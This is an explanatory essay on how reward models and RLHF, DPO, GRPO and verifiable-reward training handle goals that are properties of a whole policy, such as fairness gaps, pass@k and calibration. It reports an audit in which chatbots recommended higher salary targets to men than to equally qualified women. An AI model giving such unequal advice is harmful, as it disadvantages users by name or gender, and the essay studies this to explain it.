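# Training reward models on single-example judgments when the goal is a property of the whole policy

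## How single judgments become a training signal

Developers rarely have a full written description of how a chatbot should behave, so they train it on judgments instead. A person or another AI model rates a response, or picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives a numerical score to any response, and then adjust the chatbot until its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that a reader can find in a single response, such as clarity or politeness, but is much less suited to goals that concern how responses to different people relate to each other.

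For example, Emily and Greg have the same qualifications and are applying for the same management job, and each asks a chatbot what salary to aim for. It suggests $150,000 to Emily and $156,000 to Greg. Both answers are polite and both figures are sensible for the job, so a reviewer who read only one of the answers would have no reason to mark it down. The fault appears only when someone compares the two answers and notices that the applicants differ only in name.

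Emily and Greg are invented, but Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found the same pattern in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They sent 80,000 queries to four chatbot models, keeping the candidate's qualifications fixed and changing only first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues describe the recommendations as "individually plausible yet systematically different". Each response also gave a range to negotiate within, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges for women averaged $53,704 wide. Even the largest gap in the study would fit inside a range that size, which is a good part of why nobody would spot it from one response.

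Their audit does not show that reward models caused the gap. It could come from the text the models first learned from, RLHF, hidden instructions or how the models sample their answers, and the audit's design cannot separate these. There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed chats under different user names and compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Across the four models and tasks in that comparison, stereotyped differences were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. Training on judgments of single responses can evidently reduce an unfairness that no single response displays, but whether it does so reliably depends on how the training works.

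### Policies, prompts and raters

When a chatbot gets the same prompt twice, its wording changes and sometimes its advice does too. Eloundou and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from one or two responses, and they compare the spread of responses under each name.

Such a spread belongs to a policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that gives, for every prompt x, a probability π(y | x) for each possible response y. Some prompts arrive thousands of times a day and others only once, and these frequencies make up the prompt distribution D. Emily's prompt and Greg's are two different values of x, and the complaint about the salary advice is about π(y | Emily's prompt) and π(y | Greg's prompt) taken together.

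Raters work with much less than that. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a recipe that later projects copied widely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors judged responses. A contractor saw one prompt at a time and ranked between four and nine responses to it from best to worst. When evaluating outputs, the contractors also answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the response "denigrates a protected class". A rater can answer this fairness question from one response, and Emily's $150,000 would pass.

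Other projects use different rating screens. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows several: two answers side by side, two answers with a button for a tie, an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a thumbs up or down. He says that in practice almost everyone reduces the data to pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. All of these count here as per-example judgments because the rater sees only one case.

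### From choices to scores

Raters disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model has to treat a choice as a matter of chance. The standard way to do this is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

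P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

To fit a reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the choices the raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, with y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost, they minimise

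loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the rater's preferred response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. In the second case, the next training step moves the two scores towards the rater's order. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs like this.

Both scores in the formula belong to the same x. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to Emily's prompt therefore leaves the differences and the predicted choices unchanged. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. The data therefore cannot determine whether Emily's answer deserves a higher or lower score than Greg's. A trained reward model will still score both answers, because it uses one neural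 network for every prompt and what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others, but no rater has compared the two answers.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, has the same limit. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly for a given prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model could reach 100% accuracy and carry no information about whether Emily and Greg got equal treatment.

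### From scores to a new policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to raise its expected score. They usually add a brake. The reward model is reliable only for responses like those the raters judged, and a policy free to chase the score will wander off into strange text that happens to score well. So the developers keep a copy of the model from before preference training, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the new policy for departing from it. The standard objective is to maximise

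E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where E is the average over prompts drawn from D and responses drawn from π, and the second term is averaged over the same prompts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β ("beta") sets the size of the charge.

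This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the following proof that π_opt is the best policy. Solving the formula for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt, β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

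Suppose that in the salary case only two answers are possible, $150,000 and $156,000, and the reference policy gives the higher figure to Greg 60% of the time and to Emily 40% of the time. The raters find both figures reasonable, so the reward model scores them equally. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both answers and cancels, so the trained policy still gives the higher figure to Greg 60% of the time and to Emily 40% of the time.

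Now suppose the raters like ambition, and the higher figure scores one point more whoever is asking. With β at 0.5, the odds of the higher figure go up by a factor of e², about 7.4. Greg now gets it 92% of the time and Emily 83%. The gap has dropped from 20 percentage points to 9 because training pushed both prompts towards the same answer, although nothing in the reward concerned equality. Something like this may explain the reductions that OpenAI measured in 2024, though the study does not test that explanation. Training could also widen the gap if the reward model scored the higher figure a little better for Greg than for Emily.

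The formula for one prompt contains only that prompt's reference probabilities and scores, so Greg's do not appear in Emily's formula. In real training, the same network weights produce the answers to both prompts, so a change made for one also affects the other. This spillover is a side effect of how networks learn, and the objective does not require it.

### DPO, GRPO and checkable rewards

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps and train the policy on the raters' choices directly. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the solution above around. If the best policy is the reference policy times exp(r/β)/Z(x), then the score must be

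r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z(x), which is far too expensive to compute, drops out. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, which developers can minimise as they would the loss of a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

In DPO, the policy also serves as its own reward model. The Z terms cancel only because the winning and losing answers respond to the same prompt. If a rater had compared answers to different prompts, such as Emily's and Greg's, the two Z terms would have differed and stayed in the formula. DPO's algebra therefore requires both answers to share a prompt, whereas in ordinary reward modelling that restriction comes only from the data.

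Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses reinforcement learning but needs less computation. Earlier methods trained an additional network to estimate how well a response to each prompt would normally score, so that training could reward responses that scored higher. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped that network. It drew 64 responses to each question, scored each one separately with the reward model, and used the group's average score in place of the network's estimate. A response's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of four responses score 1 and the other two score 0, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

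The reward model scores each response before the responses are grouped, and the group only provides a reference for comparing those scores. This is therefore not a judgment of the set, even though it can look like one. If all the responses to Emily's prompt score the same, every advantage in her group is zero and her prompt contributes no reward signal, regardless of the scores in Greg's group.

Some recent systems let responses affect one another's scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses an AI judge that reads two responses together, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and scores both. It runs the judge on every pair of responses in the group, so each response's score depends on the others, but only on those for the same prompt.

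Practice has also moved away from the textbook objective. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs in which the advantage is the score minus the group mean, with no division, and there is no KL term. Without that term, the exponential solution no longer applies. In theory, the best policy is then any policy that always gives a top-scoring response, but the limited size and number of the training steps keep the model near its starting point.

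For many tasks, developers can do without raters too. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or in an instruction to write only in lower case, the check can serve as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the objective above but replaced r(x, y) with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller Tulu 3 model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding the reward model's scores to the check introduced more noise, so the team left them out.

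Checks of this kind are now used for many types of task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training across software engineering, search, office work, science and safety, among others, with 16 responses to each prompt. One of its specialised models writes a patch for a code repository, and hidden tests then return pass or fail. A check removes the rater's inconsistency and much of the reward model's error, but it still judges one response at a time, because the hidden tests test only one patch for one repository.

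### One prompt, one response

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls its set-up a "bandit environment". The environment presents a random prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Nothing carries over to the next prompt. Every method above follows this pattern, though some use several responses to the same prompt. The pattern rests on the assumption that developers can specify and score behaviour one input at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is the source of many chatbot failures.

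Developers sometimes depart from this pattern by adjusting the reward by hand. While training one of the specialised models for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to abstain when unsure, the team kept changing the reward for abstaining, to balance accuracy against made-up answers. A fixed reward was evidently not enough, and the right one depended on how the policy was behaving overall.

The standard objective includes no comparable adjustment for Emily and Greg. It is an average over prompts, and her answer and his enter separate terms. Some goals that seem to need a term containing both answers are equal to an average of single scores, and an exact test can identify them.

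## What makes a property non-decomposable

Suppose the developers of the salary chatbot want to know how much more it tells Greg to ask for than Emily, on average. They can measure this by scoring one answer at a time, because the average difference is Greg's average figure minus Emily's. If the two prompts are equally common, a program can score each answer to Greg at twice its dollar figure and each answer to Emily at minus twice its figure, and the average score will equal the average difference.

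This score doesn't work as a training target, because raising it widens the gap in Greg's favour and lowering it far enough opens a gap in Emily's. The developers want the gap to be small in either direction, but no score for single answers has an average equal to the size of the gap.

### One fixed score for every policy

A property F assigns a number F(π) to every policy π. It is decomposable if there is one fixed score r(x, y) such that, for every policy π,

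F(π) = E( r(x, y) )

where E is the same average as in the training objective. Written out in full, the right-hand side is the sum of D(x) · π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all prompts and responses. Each probability π(y | x) appears there by itself, multiplied by a number that does not depend on the policy. In other words, F is linear in the policy's probabilities. If no such score exists, F is non-decomposable.

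The definition needs the words "for every policy" because it is always easy to find a score that works for one particular policy π by giving every response the number F(π). That score will usually be wrong for other policies. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition to distinguish goals that belong to a set of responses. It also points out that a formula can include several responses and still be decomposable. For example, the mean reward of n responses has the same expected value as the reward of one.

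### The mixture test

A museum has a left and a right entrance, and visitors ask its chatbot which one to use. The museum wants half of them at each, so it gives the chatbot a score of −|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of "left" answers. Policy A always answers "left" and policy B always answers "right", so each scores −0.5. If the chatbot instead flips a coin for each visitor and answers as A would on heads and as B would on tails, p is 0.5 and the score is 0.

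If the museum's score were decomposable, r("left") would have to be −0.5 to match A's result, and r("right") would have to be −0.5 to match B's. Every policy would then score −0.5, but the mixture actually scores 0, so no fixed r fits these scores.

The same argument works for any property. Every probability in the mixture lies halfway between A's and B's, so a decomposable F must satisfy

F(mixture) = ½ F(A) + ½ F(B)

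A single failure proves that a property is non-decomposable, but a non-decomposable property can still pass for some pairs of policies. For example, policies that send 60% and 80% of visitors left score −0.1 and −0.3, and their mixture scores −0.2, exactly the average. A per-example score exists if and only if F passes for every pair of policies and every weighting of the coin, at least when there are finitely many prompts and responses. One such score is r(x, y) = F(π₀) + Δ(x, y) / D(x), where π₀ is any fixed policy and Δ(x, y) is the change in F when π₀ is modified to always answer prompt x with y.

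The chatbot has to flip the coin again for each response. If the museum flipped once in the morning and used the chosen policy all day, everyone would go through the same door and the expected score would be −0.5. Every property passes that version of the test, so it can't identify the non-decomposable ones.

The share of "left" answers is decomposable, because it is the average of a score that gives each "left" answer 1 and each "right" answer 0. The goal becomes non-decomposable when the share has to match a target between 0 and 1. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) separates "pointwise" constraints on a language model, such as every text being about sports, from "distributional" ones, such as half the texts mentioning a female character. Both examples fix the average of a yes-or-no feature, the first at 100% and the second at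 50%. A rater can check the first constraint one text at a time, because the average is 100% only if every text has the feature. The second can't be checked this way, because a text without a female character doesn't violate it.

An earlier version of this test comes from decision theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern published axioms under which preferences among gambles amount to maximising an average utility. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The museum's preferences violate this axiom. It would rather send 90% of visitors left and the rest right than send everyone right. But mixing each of those policies half and half with sending everyone left reverses the preference, because the first mixture sends 95% left and the second splits the visitors evenly.

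In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask whether goals that break these axioms are reasonable. The museum's goal surely is. Independence is persuasive for a gambler who will get exactly one outcome, because if the coin lands heads, what would have happened on tails is irrelevant. But a chatbot gives many answers to different people, so both outcomes occur, and visitors whose coins landed differently reduce the crowding at each other's doors. Treating the museum's entire day as a single outcome would restore independence, and a judge who saw whole days could give each a fixed score. Decomposability therefore depends on how much counts as one response. Here, a response is what a rater sees, which is one reply to one prompt.

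### Eight measures

The table applies the test to eight measures, with a fair coin for every response. F1 combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam. AUC is the chance that a spam message gets a higher spam score than an ordinary one.

| Property | Policy A | Policy B | Average of A and B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right 80% of the time: 0.8 | Right 60% of the time: 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
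| Entropy (unpredictability, in bits) | Always "left": 0 | Always "right": 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass@2 (at least one success in two tries) | Never solves the problem: 0 | Always solves it: 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| F1, with 10 spam messages in 100 | Flags everything: 0.18 | Flags nothing: 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| AUC | Scores spam 2, ordinary mail 1: 1 | Scores spam 4, ordinary mail 3: 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gap in approval rates between two groups | Approves only group 1: 1 | Approves only group 2: 1 | 1 | 0 |
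| Agreement between Emily's and Greg's answers | $150,000 to both: 1 | $156,000 to both: 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calibration error (distance between stated confidence and rate of being right) | States 60%, right 80% of the time: 0.2 | States 60%, right 40% of the time: 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Accuracy is the only measure for which the mixture's result equals the average of the two policies' results. In the other rows, the mixture does better or worse than the average. In the AUC row, both policies rank every spam message above every ordinary one, but B gives higher scores throughout, so in the mixture a spam message scored by A can rank below an ordinary one scored by B.

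### Four kinds of failure

Pass@k, AUC and agreement are *averages over pairs or sets*, meaning that each averages a score computed from two or more responses together. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) writes pass@k as the expected value of 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_k), where each f is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For k = 2 this multiplies out to f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂. The first two terms each score a single response, but the product f₁f₂ depends on both, so the average includes the square of the success rate.

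AUC has a similar form. Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2014), in *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions*, note that it still breaks up into a sum over pairs of data points, which several learning methods exploit. For chatbots, Pres and colleagues propose a function that scores a pair of related prompts and their responses, giving a higher score when the responses are consistent, and they average it over the policy's responses. One of their examples is sycophancy, in which a chatbot shifts its answer towards the user's beliefs. Each answer can look coherent by itself, and the shift is visible only when the answer is compared with one given to a user with different beliefs.

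The agreement row also shows that equal treatment can mean giving people the same chances or giving them the same answer. Under the mixture, Emily and Greg each have a 50% chance of hearing $156,000, so the gap between their chances is zero, but they get different answers half the time.

F1 is a *ratio of averages*. Its formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the share of messages that are spam and flagged, FP the share that are ordinary and flagged, and FN the share that are spam and missed. Each of these shares is decomposable, but the quotient is not, because the policy affects the denominator. Not every ratio has this problem. The share of all spam that the filter catches is TP divided by the share of spam in the mail, which the filter cannot change. Narasimhan, Kar and Jain (2015), in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, turn it into an average by giving each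 caught spam message a score of 1/p, where p is the share of spam. No such constant works for precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, because the filter itself decides how many messages it flags.

The approval gap and the museum's score are *functions of group averages*. Each group's approval rate is decomposable, but taking the absolute value of the difference between the rates makes the gap non-decomposable. Narasimhan and colleagues list other measures built from averages in this way. They use P, the share of positive cases a classifier gets right, and N, the share of negative cases it gets right, to form three measures: the smaller of P and N, √(PN), and 2PN/(P + N).

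Entropy and the KL penalty also fit here if every possible response counts as its own group, since both are curved functions of the response probabilities. The standard training objective therefore already has a non-decomposable term, the KL penalty, although its reward term is decomposable. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) treats entropy and closeness to an expert's behaviour as cases of one general problem, which is to maximise a possibly non-linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

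Algorithms for this general problem use the derivative of F at the current policy as their reward. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (2021) calls this derivative the shadow reward. In the museum example, it is +1 for "left" when fewer than half the visitors go left and −1 when more than half do. A linear F has the same derivative at every policy, which is why an ordinary reward can stay fixed. The museum example requires a policy-dependent reward, which changes as the policy changes.

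Calibration error is computed from averages conditioned on the model's own output. The applicants' characteristics determine the groups in the approval gap, whereas the policy determines which answers belong to a calibration group such as "all answers stated with 60% confidence". If the model starts to state 80% for some of those answers, the accuracy of both groups can change. A rater also can't detect miscalibration from one answer, because a well-calibrated model that states 60% should be wrong 40% of the time.

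These categories overlap. Accuracy at 60% confidence is the chance of stating 60% and being right, divided by the chance of stating 60%, so it is also a ratio of averages. Precision also conditions on the filter's own decision to flag.

### Problems that look similar

Long tasks often give a reward only at the end. A coding agent may take 200 steps before learning whether its program passes the tests, which makes it hard to work out which steps helped. The average test result is still decomposable if the whole transcript counts as one response, because each transcript then has a fixed score. In the mixture test, the coin flip between A and B must then happen once per task, since switching policies halfway through would produce transcripts that neither policy would write.

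A reward may also depend on history. In a game, opening a chest might earn a reward only if the player picked up the key beforehand. Capturing this rule requires a score for the whole episode, not just the latest move. Subramani and colleagues prove that whole-episode scores can express every goal that a "reward machine" can, where a reward machine switches between reward functions according to what has happened so far. But they also give a goal that no episode score can express, which is to make a certain course of events happen at least half the time, with no credit for doing so more often. A policy that never produces it scores 0 and a policy that always does scores 1. An even mixture of the two also scores 1, whereas averaging episode scores would give 0.5. A non-linear step leaves a property decomposable if it is applied to each episode before averaging, but usually not if it is applied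 to the average.

A property that combines several objectives can still be decomposable. Suppose policy A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and policy B scores the reverse. An equally weighted sum of the two scores is 0.5 for A, for B and for an equal mixture of them, which is consistent with averaging single-example judgments. The lower of the two scores is not decomposable, because it is 0 for both A and B but 0.5 for the mixture, and an average of single-example judgments would give the mixture 0 as well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that one reward can replace several only when it ranks policies by a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express maximising the worst score, using a second objective only to break ties, or improving one objective once another has reached a threshold.

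Whether a goal is decomposable doesn't depend on whether raters agree. If 60% of raters like a blunt answer and 40% like a gentle one, the approval rates 0.6 and 0.4 are fixed scores for the two answers, so average approval is decomposable. Maximising it with no KL penalty would give everyone the blunt answer. The minority might well object, but they would be objecting to the choice of average approval as the goal. A developer who wants to maximise the approval of the less satisfied camp, or to give the blunt answer exactly 60% of the time, has chosen a non-decomposable goal. Even if every rater agrees that the museum should split its visitors evenly, they cannot express that preference by rating a single answer.

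### Same value, same ranking, same best policy

Pass@k is harder to classify. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is not linear in p, so pass@k is non-decomposable by the definition above. But it always rises with p, which is the policy's accuracy on that problem, and accuracy is decomposable. On a single problem, pass@k and accuracy therefore rank every policy in the same order.

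A definition based on exact values is arguably too strict, since training needs only a reward that distinguishes better policies from worse ones. Skalse and Abate require only that the reward rank policies as the goal does, so they allow any goal that is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum. They reject the looser requirement that the reward merely have the right best policy. Any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, so nearly every goal would meet that requirement. Training in complex settings also rarely reaches the optimum, so a useful reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too.

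For rankings, the mixture test requires that if A and B tie, their mixture ties with them. Pass@k on one problem passes because a tie means that A and B have the same p, and so does their mixture. The museum's score fails this version too, as does pass@k on two problems. Suppose A always solves the first problem and never the second, while B always solves the second and never the first. Each has a pass@2 of 0.5, but the mixture solves each problem half the time and gets 0.75. No fixed score can reproduce that ranking, even though a policy that always solves both problems is still the best under both measures.

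This matters for models that cannot reach the best policy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that on any one problem, the training signal for pass@k is the signal for accuracy multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate, so the two never point in opposite directions. But the multiplier depends heavily on p. *RSPO* (2025) considers a model that solves a problem half the time and has ten tries. It fails all ten less than once in a thousand, so raising its success rate further would barely improve pass@10. The multiplier is about 0.02 in that case, while for a problem with a 5% success rate it is 6.3, over 300 times as large.

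A model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can harm another. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, and an update changes these rates to 47% and 6%. Pass@10, averaged over both problems, rises from 70% to 73%, while accuracy falls from 27.5% to 26.5%. Barakat and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on pass@k lowers accuracy whenever the gradients of pass@k and accuracy, each averaged over all problems, point in opposing directions. They illustrate the conflict with language models on mathematics and coding tasks.

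## When a per-example reward can still lead to the right policy

No fixed score for single answers averages to the museum's own score, so it is tempting to conclude that feedback on single answers cannot teach its chatbot to split visitors evenly. Spelled out for any non-decomposable goal F, the argument runs:

1. No fixed reward has an average equal to F for every policy.
2. Therefore no fixed reward has the desired policy as its optimum.
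3. Therefore people who judge one case at a time cannot supply a reward that trains the desired policy.

The mixture test proves the first claim, but the second does not follow from the first, because a reward can differ from F on nearly every policy and still have the same best policy. Without the second claim, the third needs separate support. Theorems about rewards cannot settle it, because it is partly a claim about people.

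### One policy or several

Agreement between Emily's and Greg's answers is non-decomposable, but a reward of +1 for $150,000 and −1 for any other figure still trains a policy that tells them both $150,000. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the same method for any deterministic policy, with +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. A rater with a written rule ("$150,000 for this job") could assign the salary reward one answer at a time.

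A per-example reward works here only if someone chooses the figure first. Suppose the developers don't mind which figure the applicants hear, as long as both hear the same one. They want a reward under which "$150,000 to both" and "$156,000 to both" each beat the two policies that treat the applicants differently. For "$150,000 to both" to beat the policy that changes only Emily's answer, $150,000 must outscore $156,000 on Emily's prompt. For "$156,000 to both" to beat the policy that changes only Emily's answer, $156,000 must outscore $150,000 on the same prompt, so no per-example reward can meet both conditions.

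Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a similar example, in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They consider three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the action sequences that policies might produce. Each kind includes tasks that no reward can express if the reward depends only on the current situation and action. Their algorithm uses linear programming to construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results are all for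 deterministic policies.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must satisfy for a reward to express it. These are the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, and a fifth about time. Under the fifth, an earlier event may weaken a preference between two later courses of events, but may not reverse it. The matching goal breaks this axiom if Emily is answered before Greg, because the figure the developers want for Greg depends on what Emily heard.

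Goals with a limit can break independence instead. Suppose a developer wants the most useful chatbot whose rate of harmful answers is at most 10%. Policy A has a usefulness of 60 and a harm rate of 10%, and policy B has 80 and 20%. The developer must prefer A because B exceeds the limit. But the preference flips if each policy is mixed half and half with a cautious policy that has a usefulness of 50 and does no harm. Both mixtures are within the limit, and the mixture with B has a usefulness of 65, compared with 55 for the mixture with A.

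One solution is to use more than one reward. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several numbers per action can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate ones. For Emily and Greg, two numbers are enough. The first averages to Greg's rate of hearing $156,000 minus Emily's, and the second to Emily's rate minus Greg's. If the developers require both averages to be at least zero, the only deterministic policies left are the two that give matching answers. Each number scores a single example, but the requirement on the averages applies to the whole policy.

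### Two good answers, 90 to 10

A goal that requires a mix of answers raises a different difficulty. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the developers want a 50/50 split.

Without a KL penalty, the expected reward is p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B), where p is the share of A. The best p is 1 if A scores higher and 0 if B does. If they tie, every p is equally good. Therefore, no reward makes 50/50 the only best policy. Skalse and Abate show the same thing with rock-paper-scissors, where no reward makes playing each move a third of the time the only optimal policy.

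The KL penalty changes this. As in DPO, the developers can run the formula for the best policy backwards. They start from the policy they want, π_target, and choose

r(x, y) = β log( π_target(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Then exp(r/β) equals π_target/π_ref, so π_ref cancels and π_target is the only optimal policy. This works for any target with full support, meaning it gives some probability to every response the reference policy might give, and to no others. A response that the target rules out would need a score of minus infinity. The average reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities, but the penalty adds the curvature that makes a mixture optimal.

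With β at 0.1, A's score must be 0.1 · log(0.5/0.9), or about −0.06, and B's must be 0.1 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.16, so B must score 0.22 higher than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model learns that gap if raters choose B over A 55.5% of the time.

The 50/50 policy is optimal for some fixed reward, so the second claim is false. But the raters think the answers are equally good, so they would choose each half the time. The reward model would then score the answers equally, and training would leave the split at 90/10. The reward gap needed for a 50/50 split is β log 9, which depends on the strength of the penalty and on how often the reference policy gives each answer, and a rater comparing A and B sees neither of these.

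The table shows how often the trained policy gives B for different levels of rater preference.

| Raters who choose B | Share of B, β = 0.1 | Share of B, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 20% | 12% |
| 55.5% | 50% | 15% |
| 60% | 87% | 20% |
| 75% | 99.98% | 50% |

With β at 0.1, small errors in the measured preference greatly change how often the policy gives B. An estimate from 400 comparisons is typically off by about 2.5 points. The policy would give B 27% of the time if the measured preference were 53%, and 74% of the time if it were 58%. Without any penalty, a preference of 51% would be enough to make "always B" the best policy.

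The required judgments seem stranger in the salary example, where the reference policy gave Greg the higher figure 60% of the time and Emily 40% of the time. To bring both to 50% with β at 0.5, raters would have to prefer the higher figure 55% of the time when Emily asks and 45% when Greg asks. They would have to favour Emily to produce equal treatment. If they followed a rule to ignore names, the gap would remain.

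Developers could make the correction themselves because they choose β and can measure how often the reference policy gives each answer. Raters would judge quality, and the developers would then add β log( π_target / π_ref ) to the scores. The result is still a fixed per-example reward, but only part of it comes from the raters, and it is correct for only one reference policy. If the developers reached 50/50 and then began a second round of training with the new policy as the reference, the same reward gap of 0.22 would multiply the odds of B by nine again, raising B's probability to 90%.

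The formula also doesn't guarantee much variety. If A scored one point above B in this example, B would appear about once in 200,000 answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a penalised policy cannot collapse because every response keeps some probability, but that probability can be this small.

The formula also assumes that the model can represent any policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark a response as valid or invalid. As β shrinks, the formula's best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to valid responses, with their relative frequencies unchanged. A language model may be unable to represent that policy exactly, but it can easily learn to write one valid response every time. The paper predicts that training will drift towards such narrow policies when β is small.

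### Rewards that change with the policy

In practice, Rafailov and colleagues explain, developers usually fold the KL penalty into the reward and train on

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Suppose r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 0.22. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the combined rewards are 0 and 0.22, and training makes B more common. At 50/50, the penalty term adds 0.06 to A's reward and subtracts 0.16 from B's, so both combined rewards are 0.06 and training no longer favors either answer. The reward model's scores stay fixed throughout, but the combined reward, which ordinary RLHF already uses, depends on the policy.

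Reinforcement learning with general utilities extends this to any smooth goal F by using a shadow reward for each response, which is the derivative of F with respect to how often that response appears, taken at the current policy. A small change to the model's weights changes these frequencies, and F changes by the sum of the frequency changes, each multiplied by the response's shadow reward. Expected reward changes by the same sum, with the ordinary reward r in place of the shadow reward. Developers can therefore keep the usual training update, as *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) concludes.

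For example, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If A and B both have a reward of 1, the divided rewards are about 1.1 and 10 at a 90/10 split, which favours B, and both are 2 at 50/50. If A's reward were twice B's, the divided rewards would be equal when A appeared twice as often as B. The divided rewards are the derivatives of r(A) log p(A) + r(B) log p(B) with respect to the two shares, p(A) and p(B). The paper argues that maximising expected reward itself drives a policy towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this.

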